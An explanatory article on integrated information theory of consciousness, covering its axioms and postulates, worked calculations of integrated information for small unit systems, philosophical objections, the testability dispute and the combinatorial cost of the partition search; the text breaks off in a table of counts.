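# Integrated Information Theory: Its Postulates, the Cost of Searching Partitions, and the Assumption of Memoryless Dynamics

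## What integrated information theory claims

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its causal structure cannot be reduced to those of its parts. Proponents have expressed this mathematically, so that in principle one could work out whether any system, such as a brain, a worm or a circuit, is conscious, how conscious it is, and what its experience is like.

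"Consciousness" here means experience of any kind, such as seeing a blue sky, having a toothache or hearing a tune. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) divided the subject into two problems. The first is why experience is present in some cases and absent in others. The cerebellum is rich in neurons and connections, yet experience seems to depend on the cortex and thalamus, and in dreamless sleep the brain stays active while experience fades. The second is why an experience has the character it has, for example why colours look the way they do and why seeing them is nothing like hearing music.

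### Why the theory starts from experience

Tononi and his co-authors begin by listing the properties that every possible experience must have, then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, in *Integrated information theory* (2026), describe this as tackling the "hard problem" backwards. The hard problem is David Chalmers's name for the difficulty of explaining why any physical process should come with experience at all. The usual approach is to study brains first and ask how they could give rise to experience. Tononi and his co-authors distrust this approach. As the philosopher Tim Bayne reconstructs their worry in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), it requires assuming that the marks of consciousness in humans are also its marks in other animals and in machines, and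 nothing seems to justify that assumption.

### From 2004 to version 4.0

The theory grew out of Tononi's work with Gerald Edelman in the late 1990s. They observed that each experience is a single whole and also one of a vast number of possible experiences, and they proposed that the brain activity behind it should have the same two features. In 2004 Tononi went further and stated a sufficient condition for consciousness, which he argued for using two devices.

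A person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor, can both tell whether a screen is on or off. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one of them yields one bit of information. A person who sees light gains far more information, because they rule out darkness and also every frame of every film that the screen might have shown. But having many possible states is not enough for consciousness. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera, with a million on–off photodiodes, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Its photodiodes do not affect one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if its chip were cut into a million pieces, whereas cutting up the parts of the brain that underlie consciousness is disastrous.

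To measure integrated information, Tononi divided a set of elements into two parts, replaced the output of one part with random noise, and measured how varied a response the noise produced in the other. He repeated this in the opposite direction and added the results. The set could integrate only as much information as passed across its weakest link, the division with the lowest sum after he corrected for the sizes of the parts. He called the uncorrected sum at that division Φ.

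Version 2.0 followed in 2008 and tied the measure to the particular state a system is in. In 2014, Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi published version 3.0, which took account of a state's effects as well as its causes and presented the theory as a set of axioms about experience with matching postulates about matter. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version, with a new measure of information and an explicit treatment of how causes and effects overlap. The closest counterpart to the Φ of 2004 is now φ_s, or system integrated information, while Φ stands for a larger quantity that comes later in the analysis, so a value of Φ is hard to interpret without knowing which version it belongs to.

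### Units, states and the probability table

Version 4.0 applies to idealised systems made of units, which might be logic gates or neurons, each with a few possible states such as on and off. The state of the system is the list of its units' states, so a system of *n* on–off units has 2^*n* possible states. Time moves in discrete steps. A table called the transition probability matrix gives the probability of every possible next state for each present state.

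Take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other at every step. Their table is:

| Present state | Next: A off, B off | Next: A off, B on | Next: A on, B off | Next: A on, B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A off, B on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A on, B off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A on, B on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries describe what would follow if someone set the system to each state by hand. That differs from a record of the system's ordinary behaviour, since a system left to itself may never visit some of its states. Albantakis and colleagues also assume that, given the present state *x*, the units update independently of one another. If *y* is a possible next state of the whole system, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the states of the single units in it, the probability of *y* is a product with one factor for each unit:

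$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\times P(y_2 \mid x)\times \cdots \times P(y_n \mid x)$$

A partition divides the units into parts and replaces the influences between the parts with noise. Suppose A and B copy each other. If A is on and B is off, the intact system moves to "A off, B on" with probability 1. Cutting the influence in both directions makes each unit copy a coin toss instead, so the probability of that next state drops to 1/4. Because the cut makes a difference, the pair is to that extent a whole. If each unit copied itself instead, the same cut would change nothing, and the units would be two separate things, like two photodiodes in the camera.

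The table has a row for each present state and leaves out earlier ones. It describes a system fully only if the past makes no further difference once the present state is known. Mathematicians call such a system Markovian, or memoryless. The two copying units are memoryless, but a unit that switches on after three steps in the off state is not, unless the system includes other units to keep the count. Brains, as researchers usually model them, are not memoryless either.

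The result also depends on the graining, which is the choice of what counts as a unit, a state and a time step. Tononi suggested in 2004 that Φ in the brain might be higher with cortical minicolumns (small groups of neurons that share inputs and outputs) as the elements than with single neurons, and that it would probably peak at time steps of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In version 4.0, the correct graining is the one that yields the most integrated information, so the investigator can't choose it freely.

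### The axioms and their postulates

In IIT, an axiom is a property of every conceivable experience. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the axioms with a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees the bedroom. Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, which is a condition on the substrate, the set of units that underlies the experience. "Physical" has a deliberately minimal meaning in the postulates. To exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the capacity to be affected and to produce effects. An observer could establish this power by manipulating the units and watching what happens.

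| Axiom | What is true of experience | The bedroom | Postulate: what the substrate must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something. | After dreamless sleep, an experience is there. | Its units must be open to influence and must produce effects. |
| Intrinsicality | Experience exists for itself. | The scene exists for the person waking, whoever else may be watching. | It must have causes and effects within itself. Units outside it count only as background. |
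| Information | Experience is specific. | It is this scene and no generic one. | In its present state, it must pick out one particular cause state and one effect state. |
| Integration | Experience is unitary. | The person does not see the left side of the room separately from the right. | It must do this as a whole, so that every partition makes a difference. |
| Exclusion | Experience is definite. | It takes in the view ahead, no less than that, and not the wall behind the person's head. | It must be one definite set of units, the most irreducible among all the sets that overlap it. |
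| Composition | Experience has structure. | There is a body, a bed and a wall, and the body is on the bed. | Subsets of its units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap. |

Existence is the "zeroth" axiom, and the other five elaborate on it. Albantakis and colleagues regard the list as complete. They considered adding space, the flow of time, the sense of self, emotion and several more, but rejected each because one can conceive of an experience without it. People can have some of these experiences in dreams, in meditation or with drugs. The claim that the list is complete is the reason for treating the postulates as sufficient for consciousness as well as necessary.

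Integration and exclusion largely determine what the theory counts as conscious. φ_s measures how much a partition reduces a set of units' power over its own causes and effects, and it is taken at the minimum partition, the one that makes the least difference. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, written aBC, where a lower-case letter marks a unit that is off. The unit a has a φ_s of 0.04 by itself, the pair aB has 0.17, and all three together have 0.13. The pair is a complex, and therefore a substrate of consciousness, because its φ_s exceeds that of every set overlapping it. The unit C is left out even though the three units together form an irreducible system. The 2004 version of the theory allowed an element to belong to several complexes at once, but exclusion now rules this out.

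For taking the least damaging partition, Albantakis and colleagues appeal to the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". For then taking the highest-scoring set, they appeal to the principle that what exists is what exists the most. They offer both principles as good explanations, not as axioms, so a reader who accepts all six axioms could still ask for a reason to accept the principles.

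### An experience as a cause-effect structure

After identifying a complex, the theory's proponents analyse its internal structure. Each subset of units that irreducibly links a cause and an effect within the complex forms a distinction together with that cause and effect. A relation links distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. The distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure. The sum of their integrated information is Φ, which in version 4.0 measures the quantity of consciousness.

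IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of the complex in its present state. Every feature of how the experience feels corresponds to something in the structure, with nothing extra needed. Early presentations of the theory often spoke of the brain generating consciousness. Proponents now avoid this because, on their view, the structure is an account of the experience in physical terms, not a separate thing that produces it. In *We need to explain subjective experience*, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) see a tension between the proponents' use of physical structure to explain experience and their view that experience has priority over physical things, which a conscious observer infers.

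The best-developed application concerns visual space and starts from a flat grid of units, each connected to its neighbours. Dividing a contiguous patch of the grid always cuts a connection, so each such patch contributes a distinction, whereas a scattered set of units can be divided without cutting any and contributes nothing as a whole. As Barrett and colleagues explain, the patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in the visual field, and proponents take this to be why the visual field feels extended. Proponents give a similar account of why time seems to flow, using a chain of units with connections running in one direction. Barrett and colleagues count both accounts among the theory's real achievements and note that neither requires calculating Φ.

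If the identity holds, it holds for everything that meets the postulates, however simple. In 2004 Tononi presumed that a photodiode does not consciously see light or dark, but in 2008 he wrote that "even a binary photodiode is not completely unconscious". According to Barrett and colleagues, the theory implies that substrates of consciousness tile all of space and time, nearly all of them with so little content that proponents speak of "ontological dust". This is an unusual form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists more or less everywhere. It does not imply that every object is conscious. Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022), in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, stress that only select substrates qualify. A camera sensor would still have no experience as a whole, even if its parts did.

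Large simple systems are a harder case for the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is big enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's experience would be an empty, unchanging expanse, so a high Φ should not be read as a rich mental life. This makes the result less strange, but it gives up some of the natural meaning of "quantity of consciousness", and many people will still see any experience in an idle circuit as a reason to doubt the theory.

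IIT also implies that a system's computation does not settle whether it is conscious, because two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs with different causal structures inside. Graham Findlay and colleagues (2024) compared a small network with a simple stored-program computer that simulated it perfectly. Under IIT, the computer did not have the network's cause-effect structure at any graining, and it broke up into many small complexes with negligible Φ. IIT therefore conflicts with computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. The demonstration depends on IIT being true, as Findlay and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not rule out consciousness in a machine with a different physical design.

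### Bayne's objection to the axioms

These claims rest on the axioms, which proponents called self-evident truths in version 3.0. Bayne argues that none of the axioms can support the theory. Each is obvious on one reading and rules something out on another, but he finds no reading on which an axiom does both.

The information axiom, that every experience is the particular way it is, may be beyond doubt, but the same is true of any object. A stronger reading is that a person can experience light only because they could also experience many alternatives, such as red and green screens. But people with achromatopsia, who have lost colour vision, still see light and dark. The integration axiom has similar problems. Someone can hear birdsong and feel a dull ache in the calves without the two forming any joint content, and if the axiom means only that experience is not built from simpler experiences,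 introspection cannot establish it. Against intrinsicality, several philosophers hold that what a person experiences depends partly on history and surroundings, and they are not obviously wrong. Bayne also doubts that every experience has structure. A newborn's might have none, and it is hard to see how a photodiode's could have any.

Bayne also objects to the step from axioms to postulates. Proponents wrote of "deriving" the postulates from the axioms, or "translating" the axioms into postulates, as if by deduction, but nothing about the physical world follows deductively from how experience seems. If the postulates are instead meant to explain the axioms, someone has to show that they do so better than the alternatives. Bayne would rather study consciousness the way medical researchers studied hepatitis, by collecting the signs, seeing which ones cluster, and looking for the underlying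 mechanism.

Defenders have given up some of this ground and held the rest. The page *Axioms and postulates* on the theory's own wiki concedes that the axioms are not necessarily self-evident, and claims instead that they are irrefutable, because anyone who tries to doubt them ends up confirming them. For existence this works well, since doubting is itself an experience. For integration, Albantakis and colleagues argue that trying to conceive of a divided experience leads only to the thought of two experiences, each of them unitary. It is hard to see how the same move would go for exclusion. A person can suppose without contradiction that some lesser experience exists alongside their own, on part of the same brain, and would never know of it. Barrett and colleagues, who are friendly to the axioms, admit that exclusion is not obvious from introspection and call it a reasonable assumption.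 (They also answer the worry about newborns in part: the theory permits an experience with a single component.)

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defended the axiomatic method in the *Symposium on Bayne, "On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness"*, a set of replies to Bayne's paper. She points out that most of the philosophers Bayne cites against the axioms disagree for theoretical reasons, not because they looked inward and found something different. Where people do report different things, she suggests that if a postulate passes its tests in humans and similar animals, that counts in favour of the axiom behind it. She also argues that any theory that covers unresponsive patients or machines will need some principle that observation alone cannot supply. Her argument makes a good case for having axioms of some kind, but a weaker one for these six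 in particular.

In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues come close to granting Bayne's point about the step from axioms to postulates. They now call this step an "inference to a good explanation" that rests on further assumptions, such as realism and the reduction of systems to their smallest units. Other postulates might then fit the same axioms, and Barrett and colleagues observe that nobody has shown that IIT's mathematics is the only kind that fits them.

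### The dispute over testability

In September 2023 more than a hundred academics accused IIT of being pseudoscience in an open letter. Some of them argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, that IIT accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it, and that the attack was a sign of a crisis in the computational view of the mind. They wrote that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", a line The New York Times (2025) quoted. Whether IIT is testable depends largely on which of its claims one means. Barrett and colleagues distinguish weak IIT, which concerns measurable correlates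 of consciousness in particular experiments, from strong IIT, which identifies experience with cause-effect structure everywhere. The weak form has made predictions that could have failed. They consider the experimental results so far encouraging, but the results fit either form, and arguably some rival theories as well.

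## How integrated information is calculated, step by step

An investigator using version 4.0 first computes φ_s for every candidate set of units to find which sets are complexes. The investigator then works out each complex's cause-effect structure and adds up its contents to get Φ. Each step applies one of the postulates. The two units A and B that copy each other form a system small enough to work through by hand.

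### From the probability table to a cause and an effect

The existence postulate requires cause–effect power, and the calculation gets all its information about that power from the transition probability matrix. In the copying pair's table, all four transitions are certain.

To apply the intrinsicality postulate, the investigator picks a candidate set, treats all other units as background, and makes two smaller tables, one for effects and one for causes. For effects, the background units simply have the states they are in now. If *x* is the present state of the candidate set, *y* a possible next state and *w* the present state of the background, then

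$$P_e(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, w)$$

For causes, what matters is the background one step earlier, and the present state of all the units only makes some earlier backgrounds more likely than others. The probability that a previous state *z* would lead to the present state *x* is therefore an average over the possible earlier backgrounds *v*, weighted by how probable each one is, *Q*(*v*), given the present state of everything:

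$$P_c(x \mid z) = \prod_i \sum_v P(x_i \mid z, v)\, Q(v)$$

The calculation takes the average for one unit *i* at a time and multiplies the results, so that the background cannot make the units look correlated. In their preprint, Albantakis and colleagues held the background fixed in its present state for causes too. In the three-unit example aBC, this gave unit a alone a φ_s of 0.06, compared with 0.04 in the published version. If there are no units besides the copying pair, there is no background, and both tables are the same as the original.

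The information postulate comes next. To find the particular effect that the present state picks out, the investigator scores each possible next state by its intrinsic effect information:

$$ii_e(y) = P_e(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_e(y \mid x)}{P_e(y)}$$

*P*ₑ(*y*), without the *x*, is the chance level, the average probability of *y* over every state the set could be in now, with each state weighted equally. The logarithm, which proponents call informativeness, measures how far the actual present state raises the probability of *y* above chance. The factor in front, selectivity, is the probability of *y* given *x*. It lowers the score when the probability is spread over several next states. The state with the highest score is the effect state, *y*\*.

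The score for a possible cause has the same form:

$$ii_c(z) = P_c(z \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_c(x \mid z)}{P_c(x)}, \qquad P_c(z \mid x) = \frac{P_c(x \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} P_c(x \mid z')}$$

Here the logarithm measures how far the previous state *z* raises the probability of the present state above chance. The factor in front is the probability that *z* was the previous state, given the present state. It comes from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, which treats all previous states as equally likely before taking the present state into account. The calculation doesn't use how often the system visits each state in practice, because Albantakis and colleagues want the result to depend on the system alone, and observed frequencies would bring in an outside observer.

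Suppose that A is on and B is off. The next state is certain to be "A off, B on", and the chance level of that state is 1/4. The effect information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits, one for each unit. Only "A off, B on" could have led to the present state, so the cause information is also 2. (Proponents write "ibits", for intrinsic bits, because each value is an amount of information weighted by a probability.)

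Noise and redundancy quickly lower cause and effect information. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) started with four deterministic units that had 4 ibits of each. When they made one unit enter the wrong state 40 per cent of the time, both values fell to 1.95. When they instead gave two of the units the same rule, two different previous states could have led to the present one, and cause information fell to 1.5 ibits and effect information to 3.

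### What a cut is

Cutting the set tests whether it satisfies the integration postulate. A cut, or directional partition, assigns every unit to exactly one of two or more parts. For each part, it severs the inputs from the rest of the set, the outputs to the rest, or both. Severing a connection means replacing it with noise, so that the receiving unit behaves as if the sending unit were equally likely to be in any of its states.

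Suppose that a cut θ severs the influence of the units in *X* on unit *j* and spares the influence of the remaining units, *R*. The probability that *j* goes into state *y*ⱼ is then an average over the *N* possible states of *X*:

$$P_\theta(y_j \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x'} P(y_j \mid X = x',\, R = x_R)$$

where *x*_R is the actual present state of the units in *R*. Multiplying these probabilities over all the units gives the probability of a whole state after the cut.

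Cuts need a direction because some connections run only one way. Marshall and colleagues describe a part that receives input from the rest of the set but sends nothing back. Cutting its connections in both directions would change the probabilities, so the set would look integrated. Cutting only the part's outputs changes nothing, because it has none, which shows that the set is not integrated.

The damage a cut does to the effect and to the cause is

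$$\varphi_e(\theta) = P_e(y^* \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_e(y^* \mid x)}{P_\theta(y^* \mid x)}, \qquad \varphi_c(\theta) = P_c(z^* \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_c(x \mid z^*)}{P_\theta(x \mid z^*)}$$

where *z*\* is the cause state. These are the formulas for intrinsic information again, with the probability after the cut in place of the chance level. If a cut makes the state more likely, the damage counts as zero. The value for the cut is the smaller of the two:

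$$\varphi_s(\theta) = \min\{\varphi_c(\theta),\ \varphi_e(\theta)\}$$

A set's integrated information is the smaller of its cause and effect values, because existence in this theory requires both a cause and an effect. A set with a strongly unified effect but no unified cause therefore has zero integrated information.

Cutting the copying pair has these results:

| Present state | Next state, intact | Next state, B's influence on A cut | Next state, both influences cut |
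|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B on | A on, B on | B on; A on or off, 1/2 each | Any of the four, 1/4 each |
| A on, B off | A off, B on | B on; A on or off, 1/2 each | Any of the four, 1/4 each |
| A off, B on | A on, B off | B off; A on or off, 1/2 each | Any of the four, 1/4 each |
| A off, B off | A off, B off | B off; A on or off, 1/2 each | Any of the four, 1/4 each |

When the system is in the state "A on, B off", the one-way cut lowers the probability of the effect state from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The two-way cut lowers it to 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. The losses on the cause side are the same.

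Two units that each copy their own state also have 2 bits of effect information and 2 bits of cause information, because their present state fixes both next states. But no cut affects them, so the loss is log₂ 1 = 0 and φ_s is zero.

If both units are on, the two kinds of pair behave identically, since both units stay on. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proves a general version of this for noisy units that each copy one other unit or themselves. When all three units are on, a ring of three such units has the same probabilities for every next state as a pair that copy each other plus a third unit that copies itself, but only the ring has a positive φ_s as a whole. Calculating φ_s therefore requires knowing what would have happened from the other states as well as what will happen from the present one.

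### Normalisation, and a tie

A cut that severs many connections can do more damage than one that severs few. If the investigator simply looked for the smallest loss, the answer would tend to be a cut that separates a single unit from the rest, even in a system made of two large groups joined by a narrow bridge, where the obvious fault line is the bridge. So before comparing cuts, the investigator divides each loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any system of that size. Marshall and colleagues prove that this maximum is the number of possible connections that the cut severs:

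$$K(\theta) = \sum_i |S_i| \times |X_i|$$

Here |*S*ᵢ| is the number of units in part *i*, and |*X*ᵢ| is the number of units whose influence on that part the cut severs. Connections count whether or not they exist in the actual system. The minimum partition θ\* is the cut with the smallest ratio, and φ_s is the loss it causes:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{\varphi_s(\theta)}{K(\theta)}, \qquad \varphi_s = \varphi_s(\theta^*)$$

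The division serves only to choose the cut. φ_s itself is the undivided loss.

Marshall and colleagues compared φ_s with intrinsic information in example systems of four noisy units. φ_s was 48.1 per cent of the intrinsic information when the connections were spread symmetrically, 21.2 per cent when the units formed two tightly connected pairs with weak links between them, and 10.0 per cent when one unit was only weakly connected to the other three.

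For the copying pair, normalisation produces a tie. The one-way cut loses 1 bit over one connection and the two-way cut loses 2 bits over two, so both ratios are 1. Marshall and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the larger φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues keep this rule, citing their principle that what exists is what exists the most. The minimum partition is therefore the two-way cut, and the pair's φ_s is 2.

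This result is slightly awkward, because the reason for taking a minimum is the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists, and one cut removes only 1 bit from the pair. The value also depends on perfect symmetry. If A copies B without error but B copies A correctly only 99 per cent of the time, the tie disappears, the minimum partition becomes the one-way cut through the less reliable connection, and φ_s drops from 2 to about 0.98. As the error shrinks, φ_s approaches 1, and it jumps to 2 only when the error is exactly zero.

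### Why the least damaging cut counts

Two copying pairs in separate rooms show why proponents don't use the average or the worst cut. If all four units are treated as one candidate set, the worst cut severs every connection and loses 4 bits. The average loss over all cuts is also above zero, because many of the cuts go through one or both pairs. By either standard the four units would form a whole, even though the cut between the rooms loses no information and the two pairs don't act as one system in any sense. More generally, an average would give some integration to any collection with even one connected piece, such as a brain and a chair.

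The two-room example is a convincing argument against using the average or the maximum. It is less decisive in favour of the minimum, because other rules, such as a geometric mean over all the cuts, also give zero whenever some cut makes no difference. Singling out the minimum still requires the proponents' principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists.

### Choosing the complex

Under the exclusion postulate, the candidate set with the highest φ_s is a complex:

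$$S^* = \arg\max_S\, \varphi_s(S)$$

After finding the set with the most integrated information, the investigator excludes every set that overlaps it and repeats the search among the remaining sets until the whole system is divided into non-overlapping complexes. The search should also cover coarser grainings, which treat groups of units as single units, but a group can count as one unit only if it is itself irreducible.

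A single unit cannot be divided, so its φ_s is its intrinsic information. In the copying pair, A alone has none because its next state depends only on B. The pair, with a φ_s of 2, is the complex. If each unit instead copies itself, each has 1 ibit alone and the pair has zero, so there are two complexes of one unit each.

Marshall and colleagues ran the search on eight noisy units. Strong connections linked five of them, A to E, in a loop. F had a strong connection to itself, and G and H had strong connections to each other. The search found three complexes: F with a φ_s of 0.49, the loop with 0.12, and the pair G and H with 0.06. Within the loop, the sets A, AB, ABC and ABCD all scored low because a cut could separate the last unit in each without severing a strong connection. Adding E closed the loop and raised φ_s.

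### Distinctions, relations and Φ

To apply the composition postulate, the investigator takes each subset of the complex, which proponents call a mechanism, and looks for the group of units over which it has the most irreducible effect, which they call its purview. To isolate the mechanism's effect on each unit in the purview, the investigator averages over all states of the units outside the mechanism. Multiplying the results for all the purview's units gives π(*y* | *m*), the probability of purview state *y* given the mechanism's state *m*.

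The steps are then the same as for the whole system. The purview state with the most intrinsic information is *y*\*. A cut either splits the mechanism into parts that act independently, each on its own share of the purview, or disconnects the mechanism from the purview altogether. Its damage is

$$\varphi_e(m, \theta) = \pi(y^* \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(y^* \mid m)}{\pi_\theta(y^* \mid m)}$$

As before, the investigator finds the minimum partition after normalising. The purview with the highest value at its minimum partition is the mechanism's effect, and a parallel search finds its cause. The integrated information of the resulting distinction is again the smaller of the two values:

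$$\varphi_d(m) = \min\{\varphi_c(m),\ \varphi_e(m)\}$$

A distinction belongs to the cause-effect structure only if its cause and effect agree with the cause and effect states of the complex as a whole. Albantakis and colleagues require this because an experience is specific, so a distinction that specified a different state would belong to some other experience.

In the copying pair, A is on, which means that B was on just before and will be on next. A therefore forms a distinction with the cause "B on" and the effect "B on", and its φ_d is 1. B is off, so it forms a distinction with the cause "A off" and the effect "A off", also with a φ_d of 1. The two units together add no third distinction, because splitting the joint mechanism into "A acts on B" and "B acts on A" loses nothing.

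Relations come last. For the causes or effects of distinctions to overlap, they must include the same units in the same states. Let *o* be the number of units on which they overlap, and *u* the number of units in the cause and effect of a distinction *d*, counting a unit once if it is in the same state in both. The integrated information of the relation is

$$\varphi_r = \min_d \left( o \times \frac{\varphi_d}{u} \right)$$

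To find a relation's φ_r, divide each distinction's φ_d evenly among its units, add up the shares of the units in the overlap, and take the smallest total. A distinction can also have a relation with itself if its cause and effect overlap, as both distinctions in the copying pair do. A's cause and effect are both "B on", so the overlap is one unit out of one, and φ_r is 1. The same holds for B. The two distinctions have no relation to each other, since A's cause and effect involve only B, and B's involve only A.

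Φ is the sum over everything in the structure:

$$\Phi = \sum \varphi_d + \sum \varphi_r$$

For the copying pair, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits, and calculating it requires no further cut of the whole system.

In larger systems, φ_s and Φ can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a one-way ring of six noisy units, which formed a complex with a φ_s of 1.74 ibits, but only single units formed distinctions and there were few relations. A specialised lattice of six units also formed a complex, but with 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. Nearly all of that Φ comes from the relations, whose number grows very rapidly once many distinctions overlap.

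### The change of distance measure

In version 3.0, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi instead worked out the structure before cutting the system, and Φ measured how much of that structure the minimum partition destroyed. Distinctions that survived the cut added nothing to Φ, and Φ did not explicitly include relations.

The other large change is in how to measure the difference between two probability distributions, such as the one before a cut and the one after. Version 3.0 used the earth mover's distance, which treats each probability as a pile of earth sitting on a state. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, and moving earth between two states takes more work the more units differ between them. Suppose that A is on if at least one of B and C was on a step earlier. When A is on, B was on with probability 2/3, against 1/2 by chance, and moving the surplus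 takes 1/6 of a unit of work. For B and C together, three of the four earlier states have a probability of 1/3 each, against 1/4 by chance, and the work is 1/3. According to Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, this distance was attractive because it is more sensitive to differences between states than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure used in version 2.0.

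Version 4.0 replaces it with the intrinsic difference. For two distributions *p* and *q*, this is

$$ID(p, q) = \max_s\; p(s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The effect information of the copying pair is an intrinsic difference, with the probabilities given the present state as *p* and the chance levels as *q*. Albantakis and colleagues argue that, because consciousness is one particular way, its measure should be the only one that satisfies the postulates. They appeal to a proof that the intrinsic difference is the only measure with three properties:

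- It is zero exactly when the system makes no difference. They link this to existence.
- It grows when someone adds units that behave reliably, and shrinks when someone adds units that contribute only noise. They link this to intrinsicality.
- It concerns one specific state, where the earth mover's distance compares whole distributions. They link this to information.

The property linked to intrinsicality most distinguishes the intrinsic difference from other measures. For a single unit whose next state is certain, against a chance level of 1/2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the intrinsic difference are both 1 bit. If a second unit that tosses a coin at every step is added, the divergence is still 1 bit, since the coin tosser neither adds nor removes information, but the intrinsic difference falls to 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1/2. The reasoning is that, from the system's own point of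 view, its power is now spread over two states when it has to select one.

A uniqueness proof is a better basis for a measure than convenience, but it only justifies the measure to someone who accepts the three properties. Someone who doubts that noise should count against a system, rather than just not count in its favour, has no reason to give up the divergence. Albantakis and colleagues note that the cause-side formula is not strictly an intrinsic difference between two distributions, because its first factor comes from Bayes' rule. They defined it by analogy with the effect side, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

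Nor has the proof kept the formula for φ_s fixed. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system must provide itself with alternatives as well as pick one of them. Their example is a single deterministic unit that copies itself. An experimenter can set it to on and to off and watch the difference. Left to itself, the unit is on and stays on, and no alternative ever comes up. They therefore add a term, intrinsic differentiation, which for an effect state is

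$$i_{\text{diff}} = -\log_2 P_e(y^* \mid x)$$

and is zero when the effect state is certain. The old intrinsic information becomes "intrinsic specification". The new intrinsic information, *ii*, is the smallest of the differentiation and specification values for the cause and the effect, and

$$\varphi_s = \min\{\varphi_c,\ \varphi_e,\ ii\}$$

with φ_c and φ_e still taken at the minimum partition. Under this revision the φ_s of the copying pair falls from 2 to 0, as does that of every fully deterministic system. That includes the grid of idle logic gates in Aaronson's objection, if one models the gates as perfectly reliable.

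With some noise, the pair scores again. Tanabe gives an exact formula for rings of *n* units that are all in the same state and copy correctly with probability η. For a pair it reads

$$\varphi_s = \min\{2\eta^2 \log_2(2\eta),\ -2\log_2 \eta\}$$

At η = 0.75 this is about 0.66 ibits. The maximum, about 0.75 ibits, occurs when the units copy correctly about 77 per cent of the time. Mayner and colleagues do not regard the need for noise as a problem for brains. Neurons or groups of neurons can be unpredictable because of randomness at a finer level, because a coarse description leaves out detail, or because the surroundings fluctuate. Still, two years after version 4.0 was published, members of the same group changed the verdict on the simplest integrated system because of an argument about what existence requires, not new evidence.

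### Ties and the uniqueness of Φ

Many steps of the calculation select a maximum or a minimum, and in a symmetrical system several candidates can tie. Krohn and Ostwald recalculated the standard example from the 2014 paper, a system of three logic gates, and found that three candidate causes of gate A being on tied for the highest integrated information, at 0.1667 each: B alone, C alone, and B and C together. Version 3.0 also weighted each distinction by how far its cause and effect lay from chance. That distance is 0.1667 for B or C alone and 0.3333 for both together, so the choice among tied candidates can change Φ.

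The software for version 3.0 resolved ties by selecting the larger group, because it carries information about more units. Krohn and Ostwald preferred the smaller one, because the exclusion postulate forbids multiplying causes beyond necessity. Both choices are reasonable, and the definition of Φ doesn't specify which to use. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker later centred a critique of version 3.0 on their finding that ties can leave Φ without a unique value. This is a serious problem for a theory that identifies Φ with the amount of consciousness, because a system can hardly be conscious to two different degrees at once.

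Albantakis and colleagues give version 4.0 explicit rules for ties. If several cause or effect states of a system tie, the rules select the one with the highest φ_s, then the one that yields the highest Φ if they are still tied. Ties between a mechanism's causes or effects are also resolved by choosing whichever gives the highest Φ. This usually favours larger groups of units, as the old software did, because they overlap with more distinctions. If two overlapping systems tie, neither is definite, so neither is a complex, and the next best system without a tie takes their place.

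These rules remove the ambiguity that Krohn and Ostwald described, because the highest of several values of Φ is always a single number. Two different structures could still have that same value, and in IIT a different structure would be a different experience. Albantakis and colleagues expect that in such cases, which arise in highly symmetrical systems, the structures will generally be identical from the system's own perspective. The rules also add work, because the investigator may have to unfold the whole cause-effect structure once for each tied candidate.

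## Why the calculation grows so fast

The copying pair is easy to work through by hand because two units allow only three cuts, but ten units allow about 40 million. The search for the least damaging cut must also be repeated for every candidate set of units, and that whole process repeated for every graining, so the counts multiply. Albantakis and colleagues call this "multiple, nested combinatorial explosions" and accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units.

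The table gives the counts for systems of on–off units. The rows on splits, divisions and cuts cover only the whole system, and an investigator has to repeat the evaluation for every smaller candidate set.

| What there is to go through | 4 units | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the probability table | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
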